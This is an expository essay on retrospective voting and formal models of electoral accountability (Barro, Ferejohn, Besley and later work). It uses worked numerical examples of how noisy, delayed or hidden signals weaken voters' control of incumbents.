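# What voters must be able to see: retrospective voting and electoral control under noisy, slow and manipulated signals

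## Judging governments by results, and what that asks of voters

Retrospective voting means voting for or against the incumbent, the politician or party in office, based on results during the term. For example, a voter might back the governing party because wages rose, or oppose it because hospitals got worse. Prospective voting means comparing the parties' plans and choosing the better one. Most people probably do some of both, and many votes come from party habit. Political scientists study retrospective voting because most citizens know little about policy, yet democracies rely on elections to keep governments working for them. If voters can at least tell good results from bad ones, politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to produce good ones. The strength of that incentive depends on what voters can observe.

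Walter Lippmann argued in 1925 that popular government essentially means supporting the party in power when things go well and its opponents when things seem to go badly. V. O. Key Jr. made this idea testable with survey data. In *The Responsible Electorate*, Key (1966) studied how voters' choices changed from one American presidential election to the next between 1936 and 1960. He concluded that the electorate mainly judges the past, and can direct the future only by approving or rejecting what has already happened.

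Key granted that many citizens, whom he called "standpatters", vote a party line. According to Econlib (2010), he argued that "switchers" are more numerous than his colleagues realized and ultimately decide who governs. He also accepted that a candidate's personality has some effect, but argued from Franklin Roosevelt's victories that the effect is small. *The Elusive Mandate* (Bartels 2013) treats this as an optimistic portrait of the voter and examines how well it has held up in the half-century of research since.

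Morris Fiorina extended the argument to the standpatters in 1981. The prevailing account, from the University of Michigan study *The American Voter* (1960), was roughly that people acquire a party loyalty early in life, keep it, and see politics through it. Fiorina described party loyalty as "a running tally of retrospective evaluations of party promises and performance" (quoted in Bartels 2002, *Beyond the Running Tally*). On this view, a loyal Democrat may be someone whose past experience favors the Democrats so heavily that one bad term does not outweigh it.

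Fiorina also distinguished two reasons why voters look back. In Key's account, they do so to reward or punish the party in power, which makes the election a referendum on that party. In the economist Anthony Downs's account, they do so because the past is a fairly reliable guide to what each party will do next and takes little effort to use. Fiorina's own data supported a mixture of the two. Expectations about the future weighed heavily in people's votes, and those expectations grew out of judgments about the past.

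Key and Fiorina both thought that judging governments by results asked little of voters. A retrospective voter need only know how she and the country have fared, whereas a prospective voter has to know the parties' positions, which are often complicated or deliberately vague, and work out which would do more good. In *The Theory of Conditional Retrospective Voting*, Campbell, Dettrey and Yin describe the least demanding version, in which voters decide whether the party in power has done a reasonably good job, then keep it or replace it.

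Judging a government by results takes several steps, which Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra call observation (seeing a result), evaluation (judging it), attribution (deciding who is responsible) and manifestation (turning the judgment into a vote). Moffett uses this scheme to sort the research. Attribution is difficult when the officeholder is not on the ballot. Most of the main forecasting models overestimated Al Gore's vote in 2000, when he ran as the sitting vice president after a period of strong growth. Two teams of forecasters then fit past elections better by giving would-be successors half the credit or blame for the economy. Campbell and colleagues also looked at presidential approval, using polls since 1948 and surveys since 1972, and found the same pattern. The record affects the vote significantly more when a president seeks another term than when a successor from the same party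 runs.

Party loyalty can also distort observation and evaluation. Fiorina knew that it affects how people rate the economy, but he found that a perceived improvement in business conditions could almost cancel the effect of a strong loyalty to the other side. Bartels objects that party loyalty biases the perception itself. He used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. If Democrats and Republicans learned in the same way from the same events, a person's party should not help predict her later opinion once her earlier opinion is taken into account. In dozens of tests it did help, and partisans sometimes gave different answers even to factual questions such as whether inflation had risen or fallen. This evidence concerns presidents and national conditions, and voters may well know their own rent and wages better, but it is still a real problem for the claim that knowing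 how one has fared is easy.

### Hidden effort, hidden type

Voters face what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the voters) depends on an agent (the incumbent) to act on its behalf, but cannot see all of the agent's actions or qualities.

Suppose a couple spend every summer abroad and hire a gardener to look after their vegetables. When they come home in September, they do not know how many hours she worked. Those hours are her *effort*, which means conduct that is burdensome to her, serves the people she works for and cannot be observed by them directly. They also cannot directly observe her *type*, a lasting trait, which here is how good a gardener she is. They can see the crop, which is the *outcome* and depends on her hours, her skill and the weather. The crop is also their *signal*, which means whatever they observe before deciding whether to hire her again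 that carries information about her. *Noise* is variation in the signal that has nothing to do with her, such as the part of the crop that came from the weather.

The couple's power to hire someone else can help them in two ways. The gardener may weed through a hot July because she wants the job again, which improves this summer's vegetables. This effect is called *discipline*. The couple may also conclude from a thin crop that she has no talent for the work and replace her with someone who does, which improves the vegetables from next summer on. This is called *selection*.

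*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models two terms of office with one election between them. In each term, voters receive f(a, θ) + ε, where a is the politician's effort, θ is her type (high or low) and ε is a random shock. Voters observe only the total. Whoever holds office in the second term faces no further election and so makes the least effort possible. Voters who understand this gain nothing from punishment itself, so they keep the incumbent if, given the results, she is more likely than the challenger to be the high type. The incumbent still works hard in the first term, because good results make her look like the high type. All the discipline in this model therefore comes from voters trying to select the better type. This bears on the objection in Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999)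 that voters who care about the future have little reason to punish the past. In John Ferejohn's 1986 model, by contrast, voters punish incumbents by removing anyone whose results fall below a fixed level, the *cutoff*.

Discipline and selection can also conflict. If hard work makes up for a lack of skill, a hard-working mediocre gardener and a hard-working gifted one grow similar crops, and the couple learn less about which they have hired. Ashworth and colleagues prove that this trade-off arises exactly when effort and type are substitutes in this sense. When effort brings out differences in skill, more discipline makes results more informative.

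Bad luck adds noise to voters' judgments only when they cannot see and measure it. Suppose a storm does the same known amount of damage whoever is in office. Voters can lower their cutoff for reelection by that amount, which leaves the incumbent's chances unchanged. A storm can even improve the signal. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) imagine a hurricane that reveals how well a government has maintained its infrastructure and prepared for emergencies. Voters initially expect the incumbent to be better than any challenger. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing new and reelect every incumbent. After a hurricane, they learn how prepared the government was and vote out low-quality incumbents. Incumbents therefore do worse on average when hurricanes occur, even though voters don't blame them for the hurricane itself.

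### The re-election gap

Scott Ashworth, in a 2012 review of this theory, gives the condition for discipline in a very short form. An incumbent behaves well if

B × (re-election gap) ≥ b

B is the value of re-election to the incumbent, which comes from the salary, the influence and the chance of higher office. Behaving badly brings the incumbent a private gain b, which may be a bribe, a favor to friends or just the effort saved. The *re-election gap* is the probability of re-election after good conduct minus the probability after bad conduct.

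An incumbent who behaves well can expect B times her chance of winning after good conduct. If she behaves badly, she can expect B times her chance of winning after bad conduct, plus b, which she keeps whether or not she wins. Good conduct is worthwhile for her when the first amount is at least as large as the second, and rearranging the terms gives the condition.

If B = 10 and b = 2, in any units, the incumbent behaves well only if good conduct raises her chance of re-election by at least 0.2. Suppose a good year follows good conduct with probability 0.8 and bad conduct with probability 0.4. Voters see only whether the year was good, and they re-elect her with probability 0.9 after a good year and 0.1 after a bad one. Her chance of re-election is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 after good conduct and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 after bad conduct. The gap is 0.32, which is more than 0.2,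 so she behaves well.

If luck plays a larger part, so that even bad conduct brings a good year with probability 0.6, her chance of re-election after bad conduct rises to 0.58 and the gap between good and bad conduct falls to 0.16. The better chance of office that good conduct brings is then worth only 1.6 to her, less than the 2 she can pocket, so she behaves badly. The voters are as attentive and strict as before, but the results are a poorer guide to what she did.

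The gap of 0.32 is the difference that conduct makes to the chance of a good year (0.4) multiplied by the difference that a good year makes to the chance of re-election (0.8). Because the two multiply, the gap is small if the signal hardly responds to conduct or if few people vote on it, even when the other number is large. The incumbent's overall popularity does not enter the condition. An incumbent who is certain to win and one who is certain to lose both face a gap of zero, so the election gives neither any reason to behave.

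The condition applies only to disciplining politicians, and voters can still select better ones when it isn't met. In the model in *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), some politicians always make an effort and the rest are opportunists who may shirk. When incentives are hard to provide, the opportunists never stop shirking entirely, and voters have to rely on replacing them.

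### Seven requirements

The threat of removal works only if seven conditions hold. Most concern the size of the re-election gap. The last concerns B and what voters get in place of the incumbent they remove.

1. The incumbent's conduct changes outcomes, so that voters would live noticeably better or worse depending on what she does.
2. Voters see the outcomes that matter to them, including those that an incumbent could neglect at little cost to her popularity.
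3. They see these outcomes before the vote.
4. The signal stands out from chance, which means that the difference conduct makes is large enough to notice beside the noise.
5. The people whom voters are judging cannot shape the signal.
6. Enough voters use a common standard for a bad result to cost the incumbent the election.
7. Removal hurts the incumbent and brings in someone who would act differently.

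## Punishing poor results when effort is hidden

The earliest formal models of electoral control leave out selection by assuming that all politicians have the same abilities and goals. Voters who remove an incumbent get someone just like her, so elections can help them only through the threat of removal. Real politicians differ, but this assumption makes it easy to measure how much voters lose from poor information.

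### When voters can see conduct

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) models an officeholder who gains when the government spends more than the public wants, because suppliers return part of what she overpays them, for example as campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Voters have identical tastes and see exactly how much she spends. They set a limit and re-elect her only if she keeps to it.

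She can ignore the limit, take as much as possible this term and go back to ordinary work. Or she can keep to it, take less and stay in office. The voters' best policy is to tighten the limit until she only just prefers to stay, since beyond that point she would take everything and leave. Write m for the most that she could make in one term of office, salary included, over and above her pay in ordinary work. In every term before her last she keeps

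m × (1 − e^(−rτ))

where r is the yearly rate at which she discounts the future and τ is the length of a term in years. At 5 percent a year she keeps 18 percent of m with four-year terms and about 10 percent with two-year terms. She keeps something even though voters see everything, because she could take the money now, whereas the loss of office would begin only next term.

The threat of being voted out works only if the office is worth keeping. If voters cut the salary until the office, including everything the incumbent could skim from it, paid no better than ordinary work, she would have nothing to lose and would skim as much as she could. Barro concluded that voters should generally pay more than it takes to attract candidates. The threat also disappears in a term she knows is her last. Barro thought parties might deter misconduct in that term by offering later appointments to members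 who behaved well to the end.

### When voters see only results

In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), voters cannot see the incumbent's conduct, and she has no final term. If she had one, voters who expected her to misbehave in it would refuse to elect her to it. The term before would then become her last, and so on back to the first. Ferejohn suggests thinking of the incumbent as a party.

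1. The incumbent sees the circumstances she faces, θ. A high θ means that effort goes a long way.
2. She chooses her effort, a, which is costly to her.
3. Voters receive the product, aθ. They see neither a nor θ separately.
4. They re-elect her if aθ reaches the cutoff K, and otherwise replace her.

In the simplest case, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort reduces the incumbent's payoff by one unit. Holding office is worth W per term. A payoff next term is worth δ = 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and an incumbent who loses never returns to office.

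Once she has seen θ, she has only two sensible choices. Exceeding K wins her nothing extra and falling short of it loses her the office, so she supplies either K/θ, which is exactly enough, or nothing. Let V be the value to her of starting a term in office. Working brings her W − K/θ + δV, and idling brings her W. She therefore works when

K/θ ≤ δV, which means when θ ≥ θ*, where θ* = K/(δV).

This is the condition for good conduct from the previous section. The re-election gap is 1 because the incumbent knows what result will get her re-elected, so enough effort turns certain defeat into certain victory. The prize B is δV, and the effort required, b, is K/θ. But voters cannot see θ, and the same result takes twice as much effort when θ is half as large.

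Voters face a trade-off in choosing K. A higher cutoff gives them more whenever the incumbent meets it, but she meets it less often. Her chance of meeting it is 1 − K/(δV), so they receive on average

K × (1 − K/(δV))

per term. If V is fixed, this is largest at K = δV/2. Then θ* is 1/2, and she meets the cutoff half the time.

To find V, add up what a term in office is worth to her. She gets W, keeps the office half the time, and pays for effort K/θ whenever θ is between 1/2 and 1, which averages K ln 2 per term over all terms. So

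V = W + ½δV − K ln 2 = W + δV(½ − ½ ln 2) = W + 0.153δV.

With δ = 0.9, this gives V = 1.16W and K = 0.52W. Voters get 0.52W half the time and nothing the other half, an average of about 0.26W per term.

If voters can see θ, they can work out the incumbent's effort from the result, so they can demand the same effort a in every term and remove her only if she falls short. An incumbent who always complies never loses, so V = (W − a)/(1 − δ). She complies as long as a ≤ δV, so the most voters can demand is a = δW, or 0.9W. Since θ averages 1/2, voters get 0.45W per term on average. The incumbent keeps 0.1W, the same share, 1 − δ, as Barro's officeholder.

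When voters cannot see circumstances, they get 0.26W instead of 0.45W, a loss of about two fifths, although the office is as valuable as before and the voters are as strict. The proportion hardly depends on how patient politicians are. For any δ, hiding θ reduces what voters get by between 41 and 50 percent. Part of the loss comes from poor circumstances, in which the incumbent gives up and voters get nothing. The rest comes from very good ones, in which she coasts. At θ = 1 she supplies half the effort she supplies at θ = 1/2. Her effort averages 0.36W per term instead of 0.9W, and office is worth 1.16W to her instead of W.

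Even this understates how much voters lose when effort is hidden, because voters who see θ do better by demanding no effort when θ is below about 0.63 and about 2W when it is higher. The incumbent accepts because she expects to hold office indefinitely. Voters then get an average of about 0.63W per term, and by that standard Ferejohn's cutoff preserves only about 40 percent of the control they would have with full information.

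### Cutoffs that loosen

Ferejohn mistakenly held V fixed when he chose the cutoff K. *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (Gieczewski and Li 2024), a comment on his paper with the same title, shows that V depends on the cutoffs the incumbent will face later. For example, a tough cutoff in the fifth term makes her less likely to survive it, so reaching that term is worth less to her and she works less in the four terms before. If voters soften that cutoff slightly, they lose almost nothing in the fifth term, because K was already the best cutoff for that term alone, and they gain effort in every earlier term. The same argument applies to every cutoff except the first, which has no earlier terms to affect.

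The best cutoffs therefore loosen over time. In the uniform case, Gieczewski and Li find that the share of terms ending in removal is 1/2 at first, then 0.379, then 0.338, and settles toward 0.318. With δ = 0.9, the cutoff starts at about 0.59W, above Ferejohn's, because expecting lower cutoffs later makes the incumbent willing to work harder now. It then falls toward 0.40W.

| Voters' rule (θ uniform, δ = 0.9) | Share of terms ending in removal | Voters' average per term |
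|---|---|---|
| See θ, demand extra effort only when θ is high | 0 | 0.63W |
| See θ, demand equal effort every term | 0 | 0.45W |
| See only aθ, cutoffs that loosen from 0.59W toward 0.40W | 0.50, falling toward 0.318 | 0.28W |
| See only aθ, best constant cutoff (0.43W) | 0.36 | 0.27W |
| See only aθ, Ferejohn's constant cutoff (0.52W) | 0.50 | 0.26W |

Voters gain little from the correction, and they could get most of that gain from a constant cutoff more lenient than Ferejohn's. The correction has a larger effect on the expected pattern of elections. Incumbents win more easily as the years pass, even though voters are just as attentive and their surroundings have not changed. A rising re-election rate is therefore weak evidence that voters have lost control over incumbents.

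Ferejohn's voters judge only the current term, so their cutoffs for re-election loosen over time, and a newcomer who takes office in the tenth term faces the tenth-term cutoff. In *Political accountability under moral hazard*, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2025) instead let voters use the incumbent's whole record. In their model, circumstances are either good or bad, and in bad ones the incumbent fails whatever she does. Effort also has a maximum. If effort is easy enough and politicians are patient enough, voters do as well as they possibly could by re-electing after every success and removing after every failure. Otherwise, their best rule rewards a good record with job security. An incumbent who fails in her first term always loses office. Each success makes her safer against later failures, and a long enough run of successes wins her the office for life, after which she makes no effort.

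The required length of the run depends on how burdensome effort is and how patient politicians are. In one of their numerical examples, eighteen successes in a row from the start of a career are enough when circumstances are good 80 percent of the time, the burden of full effort equals 90 percent of the value of a term in office, and δ is 0.85. A single success can be enough if effort is much more burdensome or politicians are much less patient.

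Voters tolerate a safe, idle incumbent because job security is the only reward they can offer, and the promise of security late in a career motivates her earlier on. She may have been held to account for years before becoming safe. Once she has earned her tenure, voters get nothing more from her and would like to break the promise. In the arrangement that is best for voters, they keep it, because breaking it would bring in a succession of politicians who make no effort. Acharya and colleagues also consider what happens if voters would never accept such a bleak future. The best rule then caps how secure any incumbent can become, so none is ever completely safe. A term limit of any fixed length serves voters less well than this cap.

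### Whether voters would carry out the threat

Ferejohn's voters need to know only how well they have fared, but they have to know it before they vote. If only half of each term's results appeared in time, and everyone knew this, voters could halve the cutoff, K, and lose nothing. Halving it would not be enough if the incumbent could choose between work that shows before the vote and work that shows afterward, because only the earlier results count toward K.

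Voters must also be willing to remove an incumbent who has missed the cutoff. By the time they vote, the term's effort is in the past, the challenger is identical to the incumbent, and later incumbents will behave the same way whether or not voters remove this one. Voters therefore neither gain nor lose by removing the incumbent, so, as Gieczewski and Li explain, they can credibly adopt any cutoff.

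The same indifference makes the threat fragile. If voters lose even a little from a change of government, or like the incumbent slightly better than her rival, they will prefer to keep an incumbent who has failed, and one who foresees this has no reason to work. Fearon's objection to punishing the past applies here. Voters could still stick to the cutoff if breaking it would make every later incumbent stop working. Kartik and colleagues rule out such schemes because they think a mass electorate does not coordinate on complicated strategies and each voter just picks the better option at the time. They also include a small loss to voters from replacing the incumbent, so that their results do not depend on voters being indifferent. Voters in their model can have a reason to accept this loss, because some politicians are better than others.

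Indifference might also arise by itself. *Lexicographic Voting* (Klingelhöfer 2015) combines punishment for past conduct with competition over policy. Two parties choose policy positions before each election, and the one in office decides how much public money to keep for itself. A voter chooses the party whose position is nearer to her own, and considers how much the incumbent took only if the two are equally close.

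If the parties know what the median voter wants, both adopt exactly her position, so past conduct decides every election even though she uses it only to break ties on policy. She can then limit the governing party to a share 1 − δ of the public money (a tenth if δ = 0.9), the same as in a model with no policy differences. If the parties are unsure what she wants, they usually take different positions and policy usually decides the vote. The incumbent still has some reason to limit what it takes, because good conduct wins the occasional tie, but the voter has to accept that it will take more.

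The threat of removal also works only if the incumbent minds losing office. In Ferejohn's model challengers only wait to take over, and a defeated incumbent may return if her successor fails. The more likely she is to return, the less she minds losing and the less voters can demand of her. In a strict two-party system, where the loser returns as soon as the winner is voted out, Ferejohn's method gives a cutoff of only 0.34W for the case worked above. Voters then get about 0.17W per term, compared with 0.26W when defeat is final. Ferejohn's remedy is to punish candidates rather than parties, by never re-electing anyone who governed through a bad period. He adds that the whole analysis fails if politicians can make a binding deal to take turns in office and perform poorly, and he suggests that one-party states may work somewhat like this.

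### A divided electorate

So far the voters have acted as one person. Ferejohn's Proposition 6 instead has many voters, each of whom cares only about his own share of what the government produces. The incumbent decides how to divide it, and each voter votes to re-elect her if his share reaches his personal cutoff. Under these conditions, the voters have no control over the incumbent.

Suppose three voters demand benefits of 10, 8 and 6 from the incumbent in return for their votes. She needs only two votes, so she meets the demands for 8 and 6 and gives nothing to the voter who asked for 10. He would have done better to ask for 7, because she would then have dropped the voter who asked for 8. That voter can in turn ask for 5. Whoever is left out always gains by undercutting someone who is included, so the bidding stops only when nobody demands anything and the incumbent makes no effort. Challengers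 cannot help by promising better terms, because they would have no reason to keep the promise once in office.

If voters agree to judge the incumbent by aggregate output, they recover all the control that a single voter would have (Proposition 7). Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, meaning voting on how the country is doing rather than on one's own circumstances. Ferejohn thought that his result might help to explain why surveys so often find it. He granted that voters will disagree about which measure to use, and that candidates will try to lure groups away from any measure they choose. But he thought that once voters had agreed on one, the temptation to vote selfishly would not be a real threat.

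This last step seems too hopeful. Once the results are in, a voter is indifferent between candidates, so she has no more reason to stick to the common measure than to abandon it. If many voters expect others to reward favors to their own region or trade, the bidding can start again.

The common measure also removes much of the model's appeal. A voter knows her own wage, but for national output she has to rely on statistics, news reports and other people's accounts, some of which come from the government she is judging. Partisans like those in Bartels's surveys, who could disagree even about inflation, would have trouble applying a common cutoff. Voters can keep the incumbent from playing them off against each other by judging national output instead of only what they know at first hand, but then they need someone to report it accurately.

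### An incumbent who does not know the cutoff

The incumbent also needs information. Ferejohn's incumbent knows K exactly and sees θ before she acts, so she can do just enough to be re-elected. Suppose instead that she thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be 0.42W or 0.62W, which averages 0.52W, and that keeping office is worth 1.04W to her (the value of δV under Ferejohn's cutoff). Meeting the lower cutoff gives her an even chance of re-election, and meeting the higher one guarantees it. Whenever working is worthwhile for her, she does best to aim for the higher cutoff. She does so when θ is above 0.59, and voters get 0.25W per term, almost as much as before.

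A vaguer standard does much more damage. If the cutoff might be 0.2W or 0.84W, the average cutoff is still 0.52W, but the extra effort needed to be safe is never worth making. She aims for 0.2W whenever θ is above 0.38 and risks losing the election. Voters get about 0.12W, less than half of what they would get with a clear cutoff, although they observe as much as before.

Something similar happens if luck, such as a recession in the last months of a term, can still affect results after the incumbent has chosen her effort, because then she can never be sure how much effort will be enough. Ferejohn mentions this case and sets it aside as more realistic but no more instructive. That may be fair about the general shape of his results, but how much control voters keep when the incumbent is guessing remains an open question.

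## Choosing better politicians from their record

Voters' threat to remove an incumbent who falls below Ferejohn's cutoff is credible only because the candidates in his model are all alike. Real candidates differ in honesty and skill, so voters can gain by picking the better one. But wanting the better candidate also limits which threats voters would carry out.

### Fearon's objection

Suppose a voter thinks the incumbent has a 51 percent chance of being honest and the challenger a 50 percent chance. The incumbent has idled through her term, but the voter knows that an honest politician would have idled just as much as a dishonest one. The poor results therefore don't change the voter's estimate of her honesty, and the voter keeps her because she is still the slightly better choice for the next term.

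Fearon's objection to punishing the past therefore applies even when the incumbent's lead is a single percentage point. Voters can still credibly threaten to remove an incumbent whose results make her look worse than the challenger. This requires bad results to be so much more likely under a bad politician than under a good one that they overturn any lead she began with.

Voters can sometimes both select good politicians and discipline incumbents, because an incumbent who wants to look like a good politician may have to behave like one. *Selection, Moral Hazard, and Voting*, an MIT lecture by Olken, gives a simple example. Some politicians always behave well, some never do, and the rest are opportunists who behave well when they benefit from it. Good conduct produces a good signal half the time, and bad conduct never does. There is one election, and afterward the opportunists have no reason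 to behave well.

Suppose 30 percent of politicians always behave well, 30 percent never do, and 40 percent are opportunists, all of whom behave well before the election. Voters see a good signal half the time when a politician behaves well and never when she doesn't. The chance that the incumbent is reliably good is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent, after a good signal and 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent, after a bad one. A random challenger has a 30 percent chance of being reliably good, so voters keep the incumbent after a good signal and remove her after a bad one. Voters are thinking only about the next term, but their choices create a re-election gap of 0.5 between politicians who behave well and those who don't. Opportunists therefore behave well if half the value of re-election exceeds what they could gain from misconduct.

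This kind of discipline depends on the mix of politicians. If nobody is reliably good, everyone will misbehave in the last term, and voters have no reason to prefer one candidate to another. If nobody is reliably bad and all the opportunists behave well, every politician is equally likely to produce a good signal, so voters learn nothing from the signals and are again indifferent.

### Besley's two types

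The best-known model that combines discipline and selection is in Besley (2006), *Principled Agents*. Its simplest version has two terms of office with an election between them.

1. The incumbent is public-spirited with probability π and otherwise self-serving. Voters know π but not which type they have.
2. The incumbent sees the state of the world, such as a boom or a recession, which determines which of two policies would benefit voters.
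3. A self-serving incumbent also learns her private gain, r, from choosing the wrong policy, which may be a bribe. It varies from term to term between 0 and R, with an average of μ.
4. She chooses a policy. Voters see whether they benefited, and then re-elect her or replace her with a new politician from the same pool.
5. Whoever wins serves the second term, with a new r, and faces no further election.

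Public-spirited politicians always choose the policy that voters want. A self-serving politician never does so in the last term. In the first term, she compares r now with what a second term would bring, which is another private gain, worth μ on average, plus E, the satisfaction of holding office. She discounts the future by β, so if good conduct guarantees re-election and bad conduct guarantees defeat, she behaves well when

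r ≤ β(μ + E).

Let λ be the probability that r is this small. Voters who have benefited then believe that the incumbent is public-spirited with probability

π / (π + (1 − π)λ),

which is greater than π as long as λ is less than 1. Keeping her is therefore better than drawing a newcomer. Voters who have not benefited know that she is self-serving and remove her. Both halves of the threat are in the voters' own interest, which answers Fearon's objection.

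A higher salary raises E and so λ, the measure of discipline. It also weakens selection, because more self-serving incumbents behave like public-spirited ones, win re-election and then misbehave in the last term. Nannicini, in *Political Economics*, notes that turnover, (1 − π)(1 − λ), falls as voters become better off, so frequent removals in this model are a sign of poor politicians. The net effect of more discipline is always positive in this model, because a rise of one percentage point in λ raises the chance of good conduct by 1 − π of a point in the first term and lowers it by π(1 − π) of a point in the second, which counts for less.

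### When voters detect misconduct only sometimes

Besley's voters always know before they vote whether they have benefited. Suppose instead that they detect bad conduct with probability q and otherwise learn nothing. Eric Maskin uses a similar device in lecture slides, in which the electorate learns with probability q whether a decision was right. An incumbent who behaves well is always re-elected, and one who misbehaves survives with probability 1 − q. The re-election gap is q, and a self-serving incumbent behaves well when

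r ≤ qβ(μ + E).

Suppose r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and R, so μ = R/2. With E = R/4 and β = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.6qR, and a self-serving incumbent behaves well with probability 0.6q. The table is for a pool in which half the politicians are public-spirited.

| Chance of detecting bad conduct (q) | Self-serving incumbents who behave well | Self-serving incumbents whom voters remove | Chance that a re-elected incumbent is public-spirited | Chance of good conduct, first term | Chance of good conduct, second term |
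|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 63% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 35% | 61% | 65% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 9% | 52% | 53% | 52% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As the probability of detection, q, falls, voters lose their gain from discipline in proportion, but they lose less of their gain from selection. They remove a self-serving incumbent with probability q(1 − 0.6q), which is slightly higher at q = 0.83 than at q = 1. When detection is less likely, voters miss a larger share of misconduct, but self-serving incumbents also commit more of it. Reducing q from 1 to 0.5 halves the gain from discipline but reduces the gain from selection by only an eighth. At q = 0.1, voters have lost nine tenths of the gain from discipline and about three quarters of the gain from selection.

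When detection is weak, a small improvement in challengers can also remove the incentive to behave well. At q = 0.1 a clean record is weak evidence that an incumbent is public-spirited, since almost every self-serving incumbent who misbehaves has one too. If 55 percent of challengers were public-spirited instead of 50, voters would remove every incumbent, because even one with a clean record would have only about a 52 percent chance of being public-spirited. Good conduct would no longer help a self-serving incumbent get reelected, and discipline would fall from 6 percent to zero. At q = 0.5 the same improvement in challengers would change nothing, because a clean record raises the incumbent's chance of being public-spirited to 61 percent.

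These figures depend on the replacement facing no election of her own. Besley's *Paying Politicians* has endless elections and a two-term limit, so voters choose between an incumbent entering her last term and a newcomer who wants a second. With certain detection and the numbers above, a newcomer behaves well 80 percent of the time and a re-elected incumbent 63 percent, so voters prefer the newcomer even after a good first term. But if they never re-elected anyone, self-serving newcomers would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, voters re-elect well-behaved incumbents about 69 percent of the time, and self-serving newcomers behave well 41 percent of the time instead of 60. Besley avoids this complication by assuming that enough self-serving politicians are incapable of good conduct. Kartik and Van Weelden's *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage* (2018) also traces a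 disadvantage for incumbents to the stronger pressure on newcomers to build a reputation.

### Information that weakens discipline

More information does not always improve conduct. *Political Agency and Public Finance*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, presents a model by Besley and Michael Smart in which only the incumbent knows whether public services are cheap or expensive to provide this term. When they are expensive, a good politician provides less and spends less in total. When they are cheap, a bad politician can provide that same lower level, claim that costs are high and keep the difference. Voters may then re-elect her. If she instead takes as much as she can, she loses office.

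Suppose the difference she can pocket is 40 percent of the most she could take in one term, and β is again 0.8. If she restrains herself and wins, she gets 0.4 now and 0.8 × 1 in her last term, a total of 1.2, which is more than the 1 she would get by taking everything at once. But if there is more than a one in four chance that the true cost becomes public before the vote and exposes her, restraint is worth less than 1, and she takes everything. Voters are then better at removing bad incumbents but lose more to them while they are in office.

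The result differs from the detection example because learning the cost exposes even an incumbent who has held back, which takes away part of her reward for doing so. Detection threatens only an incumbent who misbehaves, so it rewards good conduct. Besley and Smart find that voters gain from disclosing the cost only if better selection is worth more to them than the lost restraint, which is more likely when good replacements are common and voters care a lot about the next term.

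### When more effort reveals less

Politicians know their own type in Besley's model, but not in the model of Ashworth and colleagues, where an incumbent therefore has no private knowledge of her talent to signal through effort. Her effort can still make it harder for voters to judge her talent. In one of the model's examples, there are three levels of effort and 60 percent of politicians are talented. Voters see the result plus or minus luck, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

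| Effort | Result from a less talented politician | Result from a talented politician |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 39 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 36 |

Medium effort gives voters an average of 36.2 in the first term, and high effort gives them 38.6. But high effort narrows the difference between the two types from 2 to 1, which makes it harder to tell talent from luck. Since effort falls to the minimum in the second term, what voters get then depends entirely on whether they have found a talented politician. The chance that they have is 76 percent after medium effort and 69 percent after high effort. Talent makes a very large difference at minimum effort, so worse selection costs voters about 2.6 in the second term. This slightly outweighs the 2.4 they gain from the extra effort in the first. Ashworth and colleagues show that extra effort does increase voters' total welfare when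 nearly all politicians are of the same type, since voters then gain little from selection.

The same example shows that one set of institutions can support two patterns of conduct. Re-election adds 10 to the incumbent's payoff, while high effort reduces it by 5, medium effort by 0.5 and minimum effort by nothing. Voters re-elect her if the result is closer to what they would expect from a talented politician than from a less talented one, and what they expect depends on how hard they think she has worked.

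If voters expect high effort, their cutoff is 38.5. An incumbent then has a 54 percent chance of re-election with high effort and a 4 percent chance with medium effort. The gap of 49.8 percentage points is worth 4.98 to her, more than the 4.5 she loses by making the extra effort, so she makes high effort, as voters expected. If voters expect medium effort, their cutoff is 36, and her chance is 99 percent with high effort and 57 percent with medium effort. This gap is worth only 4.2 to her, so she makes medium effort, again as voters expected.

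Ashworth and colleagues say that a society stuck in the worse of two such equilibria is in an accountability trap. In the usual story, cynical voters expect little, so politicians do little, and changing the constitution may not help because the problem is the voters' expectations. In the example above, though, the worse equilibrium is the one with more effort.

In the two equilibria, voters who expect high effort and voters who expect medium effort both choose the better candidate, but they get different results. This also corrects another overreading of Fearon. Ashworth and colleagues find that later writers took him to have shown that voters who want to select good politicians can behave in only one way, so that nobody can ask whether they do it well.

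Such voters may set a more lenient standard because they have better evidence, so an outside observer could easily misjudge them from the standard alone. In another example, the result is effort multiplied by ability, and voters think the challenger is much more likely than the incumbent to have high ability. Their cutoff is 5.1 when they expect low effort and 4.8 when they expect twice as much. Higher effort makes differences in ability easier to see, so an unpromising incumbent can prove herself with a less extraordinary result.

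### Selection where discipline fails

All of these models stop after two terms or limit politicians to two. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei drop both limits, so politicians can stay for as long as voters keep them. Politicians in their model are either reliably good or opportunists. Whether voters could keep opportunists working in every term depends on how burdensome effort is, how patient politicians are and how good the signal is.

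In the simplest case, voters see either a pass or a fail each term. Let p be the probability that the signal matches the incumbent's conduct, κ the burden of effort as a share of the value of a term in office, and δ the discount factor. Kartik and colleagues show that opportunists can be made to work in every term only if

δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

If κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, the signal must be right at least 82 percent of the time. If it is right less than about 71 percent of the time, no amount of patience is enough.

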